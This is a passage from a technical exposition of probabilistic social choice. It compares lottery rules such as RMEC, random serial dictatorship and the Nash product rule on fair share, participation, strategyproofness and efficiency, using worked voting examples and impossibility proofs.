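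The factor of 2 cannot be lowered. Suppose ten voters all approve y, and each also approves a different one of x_1, …, x_10. Add ten voters who approve only x_1, nine who approve only x_2, and so on down to one who approves only x_10. At every step, counting only voters whose shares are still unassigned, the next x_i has one more supporter than y, so y gets no probability. The first ten voters have, on average, a 0.1 probability of getting an alternative they approve, but as 10 of the 65 voters they are due 10/65, or about 0.15. The same construction with ℓ in place of ten gives a factor of 2ℓ/(ℓ + 3), which approaches 2 as ℓ grows.

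*Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026) compares these figures with those of other rules. Giving all the probability to the most widely approved alternative has no finite factor, because it can leave a group with nothing. The egalitarian rule, which first makes the worst-off voter as well off as possible, can fall short by a factor that grows with the number of alternatives. Among the commonly studied rules, only the Nash product rule satisfies average fair share exactly.

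### What the stronger guarantees cost

The Nash product rule isn't monotonic, meaning an alternative can lose probability when one more voter approves it. Merging two electorates can also give an alternative a smaller share than it gets in either one alone. In one example with three alternatives, alternative a gets the largest share in each of two districts, 0.6 in the first and about 0.61 in the second, and the order of the three shares is the same in both. If the districts vote together, a gets only about 0.56.

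The conditional utilitarian rule is monotonic, but merging can upset it even when two districts agree completely:

| Ballot | {a} | {b} | {c} | {a,c} | {b,c} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters in district 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Voters in district 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each district returns 6/10 a + 3/10 b + 1/10 c. In the combined electorate, c has seven approvals and b has six, so the voter who approves b and c moves her share from b to c, and the result is 12/20 a + 5/20 b + 3/20 c. Four of c's approvals come from voters whose entire share goes to a. The maximum payment rule stops counting these approvals once those voters' shares are assigned, so the {b,c} voter's share stays on b and the combined lottery is the same as each district's.

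A strong form of consistency requires every alternative's combined share to lie between its shares in the two districts. Aziz, Lederer, Lu and colleagues prove that no rule can satisfy it while always giving everything to an alternative all voters approve. Take the ballots {a,b}; {a,d}; {c,b}; {c,d}. If the first two voters form one district and the last two form another, a wins everything in the first and c in the second. Both b and d get zero in each district, so they must get zero overall. If instead the first and third voters form one district and the second and fourth form the other, the same reasoning gives a and c zero overall, so no alternative can receive any probability.

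They therefore propose ranked consistency, which works down the districts' rankings of the alternatives by share and applies the requirement only as far as the two rankings agree. The maximum payment rule satisfies it:

| Rule | Monotonic | Consistency | Factor for average fair share | Factor for the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product | no | only if districts return the same lottery | 1 | 1 |
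| Conditional utilitarian | yes | none | order n | order n |
| Even split over approved alternatives | yes | strong | order n | order n |
| Maximum payment | yes | ranked | 2 | order log n |
| Payment in thirds | no | ranked | 3/2 | at most order log n |

In the last rule, a voter contributes her share in instalments, each a third the size of the one before. No rule that collects shares in decreasing instalments can achieve a factor below 3/2. Within this class, only the maximum payment rule and the even split are monotonic, so lowering the factor from 2 to 3/2 means giving up monotonicity. The maximum payment rule seems the better choice for a city that wants a method residents can check by hand, although it sometimes wastes probability.

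### Guarantees on rankings without ties

On strict ballots, the equal-contribution rules reduce to random dictatorship, so they give no probability to compromise alternatives that no voter ranks first. Airiau and colleagues ask what a group is still guaranteed if a rule instead treats positional scores as utilities and maximises some measure of overall welfare.

They define a core for rankings, the SD-core. A lottery p is in it if no group of voters can object to p. A group S of the n voters may assign |S|/n of the probability as it likes, and each member treats the rest as if it went to her last choice. The group can object if, by stochastic dominance, its plan is at least as good as p for every member and better for at least one. They prove that maximising the product of the voters' scores always gives a lottery in the SD-core, provided that each place scores strictly less than the one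 above it and the last place scores 0. The proof uses the same inequality as for approval ballots. Maximising the lowest voter's score protects only individuals. It guarantees each voter that the alternatives she doesn't rank last get at least 1/n of the probability in total, but it still gives a and b probability 1/2 each when nine voters prefer one and a single voter prefers the other.

Random dictatorship is also in the SD-core. A plan that satisfies every member of S must give each member's favourite at least as much probability as p does. Together, these favourites get at least |S|/n under p, and the plan has only |S|/n to distribute. It must therefore match p on the favourites, which leaves no probability for other alternatives, so no member can gain.

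The SD-core allows quite different lotteries. Take the ballots a, b, c; a, c, b; and b, c, a. Maximising the product with the scores 1, 0, 0 gives random dictatorship, 2/3 a + 1/3 b. With the Borda scores 2, 1, 0, it gives about 0.58 a + 0.42 b, which breaks proportional share, since two of the three voters rank a first. Those two still can't object, because if they put their combined share of 2/3 on a, voter 1 would no longer be certain to get one of her two best alternatives.

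This tolerance arises because a group can object only if each member gains under every utility function that fits her ballot. Airiau and colleagues note that if a gain under one such function were enough, every lottery would face an objection from some group, except on trivial profiles.

In the charity example, random dictatorship gives average Borda scores of 2.8 each for Frances, George and Helena, 3.0 for John, and 1.2 for Ingrid, who ranks the majority's favourite charity last. Maximising the lowest Borda score instead gives all five employees 2.4, which doubles Ingrid's score. The result would be the same if thirty employees, rather than three, shared the preferences of Frances, George and Helena.

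## Why casting a ballot always helps the voter

Under an equal-contribution rule, a voter who joins the election gets 1/n of the probability to put on her favourites. The other voters' shares shrink from 1/(n − 1) to 1/n each, and some may move to different alternatives because her ballot changes the scores. She gains overall only if her own share helps her more than these changes hurt her.

Some voting methods fail this test because a voter can get a better outcome by staying at home, a problem called the no-show paradox. In 1983, Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams described how, under the single transferable vote, voters who rank the same candidate last can make that candidate win by voting.

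### Three levels of participation

Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer (2015), in *Incentives for Participation and Abstention in Probabilistic Social Choice*, extended the question to lotteries. They define three conditions of increasing strength:

- **Weak participation:** no voter ever gets an SD-better lottery by abstaining.
- **Strong participation:** voting always gets a voter a lottery at least as good, by stochastic dominance, as abstaining.
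- **Strict participation:** strong participation holds, and voting gets her an SD-better lottery whenever abstaining leaves room for improvement.

Weak and strong participation differ when stochastic dominance does not rank the lotteries that result from voting and abstaining. Weak participation still holds in that case, but under some utility functions consistent with her ballot, a voter would do better to abstain. Strict participation, which conflicts with the uniform-lottery guarantee, requires that voting make her strictly better off whenever the other ballots alone would give her top-ranked alternatives a total probability below 1.

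No rule that always selects a single winner satisfies strict participation. Suppose voter 1 submits a, b and voter 2 submits b, a, and the rule chooses a from both ballots. If it also chooses a from voter 1's ballot alone, voter 2 gains nothing by voting, although she could be better off. If it chooses b from voter 1's ballot alone, voter 2 makes her favourite lose by voting. The same argument applies to voter 1 if the rule chooses b from both ballots. Under RMEC, voter 2's ballot raises b's probability from 0 to 1/2.

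### Where the other voters' shares go

Suppose voter i joins n − 1 others, and let j be one of them. Before i arrived, j gave some weight to x. Let y be another of j's favourites that i likes less than x. Then j gives nothing to y once i has voted:

1. Since j supported x, its score was at least as high as y's.
2. Voter i ranks x above y, so her ballot adds more points to x.
3. Now x has a strictly higher score than y, so y is not among j's best-scoring favourites.

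If j supported several alternatives, we can take x to be the one i likes best. So after i votes, j's share goes only to alternatives that i likes at least as much as x.

Aziz and colleagues note that the argument works for every equal-contribution rule. It requires only that the scores be strictly decreasing and stay the same when i arrives. RMEC's numerical weights change with n, but they only encode the place-by-place comparison of rank vectors, which does not depend on n.

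### Adding up the shares

Choose any place on i's ballot, and let U be the set of alternatives at that place or higher. Let k be the number of voters who gave any weight to U before i arrived.

Each of these k voters gave U at most her full share, so U's probability was at most k/(n − 1). After i votes, each of them gives U her whole 1/n, because her share goes only to alternatives that i likes at least as much as something in U. Voter i adds her own 1/n, so U now has at least (k + 1)/n. The difference between these two bounds is

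$$\frac{k+1}{n}-\frac{k}{n-1}\;=\;\frac{n-1-k}{n(n-1)}\;\ge\;0.$$

The fractions are equal only when k = n − 1, and then both are 1. In that case every other voter already gave at least some of their share to U, and after i votes they all give U their whole share. So U's probability rises unless it was already 1. Since this holds at every place on i's ballot, RMEC satisfies strong participation. Taking U to be her top set gives strict participation.

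With 100 voters and k = 49, the bounds are 49/99 (about 0.495) and 0.5. With k = 98, they differ by only 1/9,900. Aziz and colleagues use the same comparison in *Fair mixing* to prove strict participation for the conditional utilitarian rule.

We can also bound the gain by the probability p that U had before. The others still give U at least p(n − 1)/n, and i adds 1/n, so the new probability is at least

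$$p+\frac{1-p}{n}.$$

When a voter joins and brings the electorate to n, the probability p of her top set thus rises by at least (1 − p)/n. For example, if she is the 100th voter and her top set had probability 0.4, it gains at least 0.006. That may be too small to justify a trip to the polling station, since strict participation requires only that the gain be positive.

The gain can be larger when her ballot also breaks other voters' ties. Suppose three voters submit {a,b}, c; a, b, c; and b, a, c. Alternatives a and b have equal rank vectors, so each gets 1/2. If a fourth voter submits a, b, c, the first voter's whole share goes to a, and the lottery becomes 3/4 a + 1/4 b. If the first voter's share had stayed evenly split, a would have received only 5/8.

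### Voters who arrive together

The guarantee covers one voter at a time. A group can lose by voting even though each member gains by joining the rest. Take 14 voters with approval ballots:

- 4 voters approve {y}
- 8 voters approve {z, x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄}
- 2 voters approve {z}

RMEC returns 5/7 z + 2/7 y. Four more voters then arrive, who approve {x₁, y}, {x₂, y}, {x₃, y} and {x₄, y}. Like the core voters in the earlier example, each newcomer gives her share to her private alternative, which has nine approvals to y's eight. The probability of y falls from 4/14 to 4/18. Each newcomer now gets an alternative she approves with probability 5/18 (about 0.278), compared with 2/7 (about 0.286) if all four had abstained.

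RSD can also make a whole group worse off by voting, as Brandl and colleagues show in an example with four voters. They state that no rule can satisfy strict participation for groups.

### How easily the property is lost

Strict participation is easy to achieve without efficiency. The even split satisfies it because a newcomer only scales down the other voters' contributions and adds her own. It is harder to keep voters from supporting dominated alternatives while ensuring that a newcomer's ballot doesn't shift the other voters' shares to alternatives she dislikes.

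An obvious repair is to remove Pareto-dominated alternatives and let each voter support one of her remaining favourites, say the alphabetically first. Aziz and colleagues show that this repair fails even strong participation:

- Voter 1: a, e, d, f, b, c
- Voter 2: {b,c,d,f}, a, e
- Voter 3: e, a, {b,c,d,f}
- Voter 4: e, c, {b,f}, a, d
- Voter 5: e, {b,f}, c, a, d

Suppose voter 1 doesn't vote. Voters 3, 4 and 5 support e. Among voter 2's favourites, b dominates d, which leaves b, c and f. She supports b, so the lottery is 1/4 b + 3/4 e.

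If voter 1 votes, f dominates b, because she prefers f and everyone else ranks the two equally. Her ballot also rescues d, which she ranks above b, c and f. Voter 2 must now choose from c, d and f, so she supports c, and the lottery becomes 1/5 a + 1/5 c + 3/5 e. The table gives voter 1's running totals:

| | a | to e | to d | to f | to b | to c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
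| Votes | 1/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 1 |

By voting, she gives her last choice, c, a probability of 1/5 that it didn't have before. If she cares mainly about avoiding c, she is better off not voting. Weak participation still holds in this example because her favourite also gains probability.

Voter 1's ballot removed b because she ranks it below f, but c could then take its place, and she likes c even less than b. Scores prevent this because her ballot can move an alternative past b only if she ranks it above b. Under RMEC, b, c and f have equal rank vectors when voter 1 abstains, so voter 2 splits her share among them. When voter 1 votes, that whole share goes to f, voter 1's favorite of the three.

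A second variant has each voter split her share evenly among her undominated favourites. Aziz and colleagues say that the same ballots are a counterexample to it, but voter 1 gains by voting. The probability of c falls from 1/12 to 1/15, and all her other running totals rise. Deleting d from every ballot does produce a counterexample. Voter 2 then splits her share among b, c and f if voter 1 abstains, but only between c and f if voter 1 votes, so the probability of c rises from 1/12 to 1/10.

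### What other rules achieve

| Rule | Participation | SD-efficient with ties |
|---|---|---|
| RMEC and other equal-contribution rules | strict | no |
| MR | strict | no |
| RSD | strict | no |
| Uniform lottery over Borda winners | strong | yes |
| Serial dictatorship in a fixed order | strong | yes |
| Maximal lotteries | weak | yes |

RSD inserts a new voter at a random point in any given order of the others. She comes first with probability 1/n, and then one of her favourites wins. If she comes later, she chooses from a set that still contains the alternative that would have won without her, so she does at least as well as if she had not voted.

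Aziz proves that MR satisfies strict participation, even though MR can lower an alternative's probability when a voter moves it up her ballot. In the first round, a voter who joins does not change the smallest sets outside her top set, and each of those sets receives at most (n − 1)/n of the weight it had before she joined. The same reasoning applies inside those sets in later rounds.

The uniform lottery over Borda winners satisfies strong participation because an alternative can catch or pass a previous winner only if the added voter ranks it at least as high. It fails strict participation because one ballot changes nothing when the winner's lead is large enough. The rule that gives all probability to the alternative with the best rank vector also satisfies strong participation but fails strict participation. Aziz and colleagues write that this rule fails even strong participation, but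 their example shows only that a minority voter's ballot has no effect.

Brandl and colleagues show that no rule can satisfy strict participation if it uses only majority margins and always elects a unanimous favourite. If the only ballots are one or two that rank *a* above *b*, then *a* wins with certainty. When a third voter joins the two and ranks *b* above *a*, the margin is the same as with one ballot, so *a* still wins with certainty and the third voter gains nothing by voting.

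Maximal lotteries, which no other lottery beats in an expected majority vote, also use only majority margins. Suppose two voters submit the ranking a, b, c, two submit b, c, a, and two submit c, a, b. The maximal lottery gives each alternative 1/3. If a seventh voter submits a, b, c, the lottery becomes 3/7 a + 1/7 b + 3/7 c. Her favourite gains probability, but so does her last choice, which violates strong participation. RMEC returns 3/7 a + 2/7 b + 2/7 c.

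This failure affects more than maximal lotteries. A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) proves that with at least four alternatives and at least 12 voters, no rule that always gives a Condorcet winner probability 1 can satisfy strong participation. With four alternatives and at most 11 voters, some rule meets both conditions.

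### Combining strict participation with SD-efficiency

Random dictatorship satisfies both strict participation and SD-efficiency when ballots have no ties, but no rule in the table satisfies both when ties are allowed. Brandl and colleagues asked in 2015 whether any rule can satisfy both on ballots with ties, and Brandt still listed the question as open in 2017.

For approval ballots, Aziz and colleagues prove that the Nash product rule, which is efficient, also satisfies strict participation. The rule maximises the product of the voters' utilities, which is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms. Suppose a newcomer's utility fell when she voted. Going back to the old lottery would raise the logarithm of her utility without lowering the sum for the other voters, because the old lottery maximised that sum. The new lottery therefore could not be optimal.

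Suppose her utility stayed the same, strictly between 0 and 1. The old lottery would still be optimal, and it would give positive weight to an alternative she approves and to one she doesn't. Moving a tiny amount of weight from the second to the first has no first-order effect on the sum of the other voters' log utilities, because the old lottery already maximized that sum. But it raises the logarithm of her utility to first order, so the old lottery cannot be optimal, a contradiction. If her utility was 0 before, it must rise, because the rule gives every voter positive utility.

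With at least four alternatives, no anonymous and neutral rule can satisfy both strict participation and a stronger form of efficiency, even without ties. This result, from *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022), depends on how voters compare lotteries. If one alternative is drawn from each of two lotteries, p and q, a voter is assumed to prefer p when its alternative is more likely to be the better of the two than the worse.

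The proof starts with ten ballots on which efficiency requires a to win for certain. An eleventh voter then submits the ranking d, a, b, c. For her to gain by voting, d must become more likely than b and c together. A twelfth voter submits d, a, c, b, which makes b, c and d interchangeable, and efficiency again requires a to win for certain. The twelfth voter is worse off for voting, because in the previous lottery d was more likely than b and c together, the two alternatives she ranks below a.

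## When a false ballot pays

Under an equal-contribution rule, a voter never does worse by voting honestly than by not voting, but she may do better by casting a false ballot. Under RMEC, some false ballots serve her better than an honest one no matter how strongly she feels about each alternative.

### Full and weak strategyproofness

If the other voters' ballots stay fixed, a voter gets lottery p with her honest ballot and lottery q with some false one.

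- **Full strategyproofness,** the condition in Gibbard's theorem: p is always at least as good for her as q, by stochastic dominance.
- **Weak strategyproofness:** q is never SD-better for her than p.

The full and weak forms of strategyproofness differ, as strong and weak participation do, when stochastic dominance does not rank p and q, so that the lie pays under only some of the utility functions that fit the voter's true ranking. Only the full form forbids such a lie. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2016), in *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving*, prefer the weak form because a rule can fail the full one because of a single far-fetched utility function. Failing the weak form is more serious, since some lie then pays under every utility function that fits the voter's true ranking.

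Aziz also uses a condition between the two, which compares lotteries place by place from the top. The lottery with more probability on the voter's top set is better. If the lotteries tie there, the one with more probability on her second set is better, and so on. For a voter who ranks a, b, c, d in that order, he compares 0.4 a + 0.1 b + 0.5 c with 0.4 a + 0.3 b + 0.3 d. The second lottery is better under this condition because the two tie on a and it gives b more. Stochastic dominance doesn't rank them, because the second lottery also gives d a 0.3 chance and the first gives d none.

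### A lie that costs nothing under RMEC

Aziz and colleagues show with three voters that RMEC fails even the weak form:

- Voter 1: a, b, c, d, e
- Voter 2: e, d, c, b, a
- Voter 3: {c,d}, {a,b,e}

Voter 1 gives her third of the probability to a, and voter 2 gives hers to e. Voter 3 ranks c and d joint first. Each has one first place, but only d also has a second place, so voter 3's third goes to d. The lottery is 1/3 a + 1/3 d + 1/3 e.

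Voter 1 would rather see voter 3's share go to c. If she reports a, c, b, e, d, the rank vectors become (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) for c and (1, 1, 0, 0, 1) for d, so c gets the share and the lottery is 1/3 a + 1/3 c + 1/3 e. If u is voter 1's utility function, she gains (u(c) − u(d))/3, which is positive whenever u is consistent with her true ranking. Swapping only b and c on her ballot would have had the same effect.

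Voter 1 loses nothing by lying, because a is still her only favourite and still receives her share. An honest ballot always makes the best use of a voter's own 1/n, so a lie can help her only by moving the share of another voter who has several favourites.

RMEC's steep scores limit lies of this kind. If voter 1 changes only the places below first on her ballot, she can affect the comparison between c and d only when they have equally many first places. With evenly spaced scores, a voter who moves one alternative up to second place and another down to last can add up to m − 3 points to the gap between them. With ten alternatives, that is seven points, enough to overturn a lead in first places.

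A voter who wants to gain by lying needs to know roughly how the others will vote. Lederer considers this another objection to manipulable rules, because some voters have more resources than others for getting that information.

### Strict ballots, two voters and approval ballots

A voter can't gain by lying, even by reporting a false tie, if every other voter has a single favourite. The others' shares go to their favourites whatever she submits, and an honest ballot makes the best use of her own share. This covers all profiles of strict ballots, where RMEC is random dictatorship.

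A voter also cannot gain from a false ballot when there are only two voters. The other voter gives one first place to each of her favourites, so the first voter's ballot alone determines which of them get the other voter's share. If the first voter is honest, that share goes to the ones she likes best.

The argument is longer for approval ballots because the other voters may each have many favourites. Suppose voter i truly approves the set T, and let j be any other voter. Let M be the largest number of approvals that any alternative approved by j receives from voters other than i. The next step concerns the alternatives that both i and j approve.

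1. If one of them has M approvals, i's honest ballot raises it to M + 1. Nothing outside T can match that, so j's whole share goes to T.
2. If the best of them has M − 1, i's honest ballot brings it level with the leaders outside T, and j splits her share among them all. If i withheld an approval from an alternative in T, T would have fewer places in that tie or none. If she approved something outside T, she would add a competitor or put one of the leaders ahead of T.
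3. If they all have fewer than M − 1, one ballot can't bring them level.

In every case, an honest ballot gets T as much of j's share as any approval ballot could. It also gives T all of i's own share, so it is best overall. The conditional utilitarian rule is the same as RMEC on approval ballots, apart from exact copies. Aziz and colleagues credit Duddy in *Fair mixing* with noting that this rule is strategyproof.

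Other fair rules for approval ballots lack this protection. Suppose three voters approve {a,b}, {b} and {c}. The egalitarian rule, which makes the worst-off voter as well off as possible, returns 1/2 b + 1/2 c. If voter 1 claims to approve only a, the rule gives each alternative probability 1/3, and her chance of getting something she likes rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Under the conditional utilitarian rule, her chance is 2/3 whether or not she tells this lie. Aziz and colleagues show that voters cannot gain by lying under the egalitarian rule if the organiser can keep them away from whatever they claimed to dislike. A club could do this by barring members from meetings they said they couldn't attend. Voter 1's lie would then reduce her chance to 1/3, because she would lose access to b.

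### Where the protection on approval ballots ends

The argument for approval ballots covers only voters who lie alone. In the earlier example with 100 voters, the 49 who approve y each get utility 0.01. If all 49 claim to approve only y, each gets 0.49, though a voter who does this alone gains nothing. Aziz and colleagues point out that on approval ballots, preventing groups from gaining by lying conflicts even with ex post efficiency.

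The false ballot must also have only two levels. An election that asks for rankings can't guarantee this, even if every voter's true preferences are of the approve-or-not kind:

- Voter 1: a, {b,c}
- Voter 2: {a,b}, c
- Voter 3: b, {a,c}

Alternatives a and b each have two first places and one second, so voter 2 splits her share and each gets 1/2. If voter 1 moves b to third place by reporting a, c, b, voter 2's whole share goes to a, whose probability rises to 2/3. Aziz and colleagues list RMEC as strategyproof for such preferences, but that holds only if ballots allow just two levels.

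This lie works with any strictly decreasing scores, so every equal-contribution rule fails the weak form with three voters and three alternatives. The rules also fail with any larger numbers, because voter 1 still gains when we add voters who are indifferent among everything and alternatives that every voter ties with c. They satisfy the weak form with two voters, as shown above, and with two alternatives, because no ballot can then have more than two levels.

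### False ties under the maximal recursive rule

Aziz shows that MR fails the full form with five voters:

- Voters 1 and 2: a, b, c
- Voters 3 and 4: {b,c}, a
- Voter 5: c, b, a

| Voter 1's ballot | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c (honest) | 2/5 | 0 | 3/5 |
| {a,b}, c (false) | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |

When voter 1 is honest, c is in three top sets and b is in two, so voters 3 and 4 give their shares to c. If voter 1 adds b to her top set, b ties with c, and voters 3 and 4 split their shares between b and c. But b is now also ahead of a, so voter 1's own share moves from a to b. If a is worth 1 to her, b is worth u and c is worth 0, her expected value is 2/5 when she is honest and 1/5 + 2u/5 when she lies. The lie benefits her only if u is more than 1/2.

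RMEC returns the same lottery when voter 1 is honest. When she lies, it gives all of voters 3 and 4's shares to b, because b has more second places than c, and the lottery becomes 1/5 a + 3/5 b + 1/5 c. The same lie benefits voter 1 under RMEC whenever u is more than 1/3.

Aziz claims that MR satisfies the place-by-place condition and therefore the weak form. Changing one ballot in his own example refutes this. Let voter 3 submit a, b, c like voters 1 and 2. Now a is in three top sets, so it keeps voter 1's share even if she adds b:

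| Voter 1's ballot | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c (honest) | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| {a,b}, c (false) | 3/5 | 1/10 | 3/10 |

The false tie moves a probability of 1/10 from voter 1's last choice to her second choice with no offsetting loss, so she benefits under every utility function that fits her ranking.

In the earlier three-voter example for MR, a false tie even raises the probability of the liar's favourite, from 1/2 to 5/9.

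Aziz supports the claim with a proof sketch that compares how much weight a voter's favourites get, within each set the rule visits, when she votes honestly and when she lies. Its weak point is that a lie can change which sets the rule visits. In the 5/9 example, alternative a does get more weight in the first round if she votes honestly, but her lie creates the set {a,b}, and b's weight then passes to a.

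### A small election inside each tie

When a voter has several favourites, the other voters in effect hold an election for her share. If a rule always gave the whole share to one alternative, based on how the others rank her favourites, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem would apply to this election. If three or more of her favourites could win, either a single voter would decide the outcome or somebody could sometimes gain by lying. A liar whose own favourite is not among those favourites would risk nothing, and a successful lie would move 1/n of the probability from an alternative the liar likes less to one she likes more. The rule would therefore fail the weak form too.

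With only two favourites, a majority vote between them would be safe from false ballots, but RMEC still isn't, because it counts the places voters give them. In the first example, voter 1 ranked c above d on both her ballots, and she won the share for c by changing the places she gave them.

RSD holds the small election by drawing another voter at random. In that example, if voter 3 comes first, voters 1 and 2 are equally likely to come next. Voter 1 would choose c and voter 2 would choose d, so c and d each get 1/6. Voter 1 can't change this by ranking b differently. RSD satisfies the full form on all ballots, but it isn't SD-efficient when ballots contain ties.

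### Why no fair repair is SD-efficient

On approval ballots, no strategyproof and efficient rule can guarantee every voter 1/n of the probability for alternatives she approves. Aziz and colleagues attribute this result to Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong (2005). Two later theorems about ranked ballots with ties assume only the weak form.

In *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, Brandl and colleagues consider rules that agree with random dictatorship whenever each voter has a single favourite, as RMEC, MR and RSD all do. They prove that with at least four voters and at least four alternatives, no such rule can be anonymous, neutral, SD-efficient and weakly strategyproof at the same time.

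The proof supposes that a rule has all these properties and works out what it must return at a series of profiles. The first is:

- Voter 1: {a,c}, {b,d}
- Voter 2: {b,d}, {a,c}
- Voter 3: {a,d}, b, c
- Voter 4: {b,c}, a, d

Swapping a with b and c with d leaves the collection of ballots unchanged, so a and b must have equal probabilities, and so must c and d. Moving any probability from c and d to a and b would help voters 3 and 4 and leave the other two no worse off, so the lottery must be 1/2 a + 1/2 b.

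From there, the proof changes one ballot at a time and uses weak strategyproofness to limit how the lottery can respond. It ends at this profile:

- Voter 1: c, {a,b}, d
- Voter 2: b, {a,c}, d
- Voter 3: a, d, {b,c}
- Voter 4: b, c, a, d

Each voter has a single favourite, so the rule must return 1/4 a + 1/2 b + 1/4 c. But the earlier steps imply that if voter 4 reported {b,c}, a, d, the rule would return 1/2 b + 1/2 c. This lie would move 1/4 from a, her third choice, to c, her second, which contradicts weak strategyproofness.

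Brandl, Brandt, Eberl and Geist proved with computer assistance that, with at least four voters and four alternatives, no anonymous and neutral rule is both SD-efficient and weakly strategyproof. A designer therefore cannot get both properties by giving up random dictatorship.

They treated the probability of each alternative at each profile as an unknown number and wrote the conditions as equations and inequalities. With four voters and four alternatives, 60,865 profiles remain even when those that differ only in names are counted once, and this made the problem too large. So they started from the first profile above and followed only chains of up to four small changes to a ballot, such as breaking a tie or swapping two neighbours. A solver showed within minutes that no numbers satisfied all the conditions. The contradiction needs 94 conditions on 47 profiles, and the proof checker Isabelle/HOL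 verified it. Because the chains contain only small changes, the theorem holds even if a rule has to deter only small lies.

Most of the assumptions are necessary. RSD satisfies all of them except SD-efficiency, maximal lotteries satisfy all except weak strategyproofness, and serial dictatorship in a fixed order satisfies all except anonymity. The proof uses only part of neutrality, and whether the theorem holds without neutrality is open. The minimum of four alternatives is also necessary, since RSD meets every condition when there are three or fewer.

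### What weak strategyproofness allows

On strict ballots, many more rules satisfy weak strategyproofness than the full form. Brandt and Lederer prove that a rule that uses only first choices is weakly strategyproof exactly when a voter who changes the lottery by naming a different favourite always lowers the probability of her true favourite.

Their earlier rule, for example, gives each alternative a probability proportional to a power of its first-place count, here the square. Suppose two voters rank a first, two rank b first, and a fifth truthfully ranks c first, then b, then a. The lottery is 4/9 a + 4/9 b + 1/9 c. If the fifth voter ranks b first instead, it becomes 4/13 a + 9/13 b. With c worth 1 to her and a worth 0, she gains if b is worth more than 13/29, or about 0.45, so the rule fails the full form of strategyproofness. It passes the weak form because naming another favourite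 always takes probability away from a voter's true favourite, and a voter who cares almost only about that favourite would not do it. In 2013 Aziz asked whether any anonymous rule besides random dictatorship is both weakly strategyproof and ex post efficient, and this rule is both when ballots are strict.

Lederer instead asks which voters have no reason to lie under a given rule. One of his rules chooses an alternative for certain if all but k voters rank it first, and otherwise uses random dictatorship. In an example with ten voters and k = 1, eight rank b first, one has the true ranking a, b, c, and one ranks c first. If the voter who prefers a is honest, the lottery is 1/10 a + 8/10 b + 1/10 c. If she ranks b first instead, b wins for certain. If a is worth 1 to her and c is worth 0, she gains by lying when b is worth more than 1/2. In general, voters have no reason to lie if the gap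 in value between their first and second choices is at least k times the gap between their second and last.

Stronger ways of comparing lotteries rule out some of these possibilities. One, which Brandt and colleagues also used to study participation, ranks a lottery higher if it is more likely to produce the better alternative. This method ranks every pair of lotteries, so weak and full strategyproofness are the same. They prove that, under this comparison, no anonymous and neutral rule is both strategyproof and efficient when there are at least four alternatives, even on strict ballots.

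Brandt and Lederer's results for ballots with ties are mostly negative, even under stochastic dominance. They reprove the computer-assisted theorem in less than two pages, using 13 profiles. They also consider rules that always give equal probability to every alternative they might choose. With at least three voters and three alternatives, any such rule that is ex post efficient and weakly strategyproof chooses only among the favourites of one or two fixed voters, so it cannot be anonymous.

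This result does not apply to RSD because its probabilities can be unequal. Brandt and Lederer leave open whether, with ties, every weakly strategyproof and ex post efficient rule must give probability only to alternatives that some voter ranks first.

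## How much the lotteries waste

RMEC is neither weakly strategyproof nor SD-efficient. It never gives probability to a dominated alternative, but it can mix undominated alternatives in a way that reduces some voters' chances of getting alternatives they prefer without benefiting anyone.

### Dominated alternatives get nothing

RMEC and the other equal-contribution rules are all ex post efficient, by the earlier argument about running totals. If y Pareto-dominates x, every voter with x in her top set also has y there, and y scores higher, so x gets no probability.

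Aziz shows that MR is also ex post efficient. Suppose every voter likes y at least as much as x, and at least one voter prefers y. In every round, any voter who has x among her favourites also has y among them, so any smallest set that contains x also contains y. The rounds continue until every voter is indifferent between all the alternatives in each set. At least one voter is not indifferent between x and y, so x must drop out before the rounds end.

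### Ten voters who fail to coordinate

Aziz and colleagues show that RMEC isn't SD-efficient with these approval ballots:

- Voters 1 to 4: {d}
- Voters 5 and 6: {c,d}
- Voters 7 and 8: {b,d}
- Voter 9: {a,b}
- Voter 10: {a,c}

Alternative d has eight approvals, b and c have three each, and a has two. Voters 1 to 8 give their shares to d, voter 9 gives hers to b, and voter 10 gives hers to c. The lottery is 8/10 d + 1/10 b + 1/10 c.

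The lottery 9/10 d + 1/10 a is better for voters 1 to 4 and just as good for everyone else. It moves 1/10 away from each of b and c and adds 1/10 to each of a and d. Voters 1 to 4 approve only d, so they gain 1/10. Each of voters 5 to 10 approves exactly one of b and c and exactly one of a and d, so she loses 1/10 and gains 1/10.

RSD returns about 0.07 a + 0.10 b + 0.10 c + 0.74 d, which allows the same kind of improvement. The table gives each voter's probability of getting an alternative she approves, before and after we move all the weight on b and c to a and d.

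| Voters | RMEC | RMEC, improved | RSD | RSD, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| 5 to 8 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 9 and 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The recoverable amount is 0.100 under RMEC and 0.095 under RSD, so RMEC wastes slightly more here. In the earlier profile with five approval ballots ({d}; {c,d}; {a,b}; {a,c}; {b,d}), the same shift recovers 1/10 under RMEC and 1/6 under RSD.

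In the ten-voter example, the improved lottery violates proportional share, which entitles voters 9 and 10 to a total of 2/10 on a, b and c. The improved lottery gives these alternatives only 1/10. Any other improvement violates proportional share too, because d can get at most 8/10, and voters 5 to 8 then keep their 9/10 only if b and c get at least 1/10 each, which is RMEC's lottery again. The Nash product rule returns 4/5 d + 1/5 a, which is efficient and satisfies proportional share, but voters 5 to 8 fall from 9/10 to 8/10.

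### Why only the support matters

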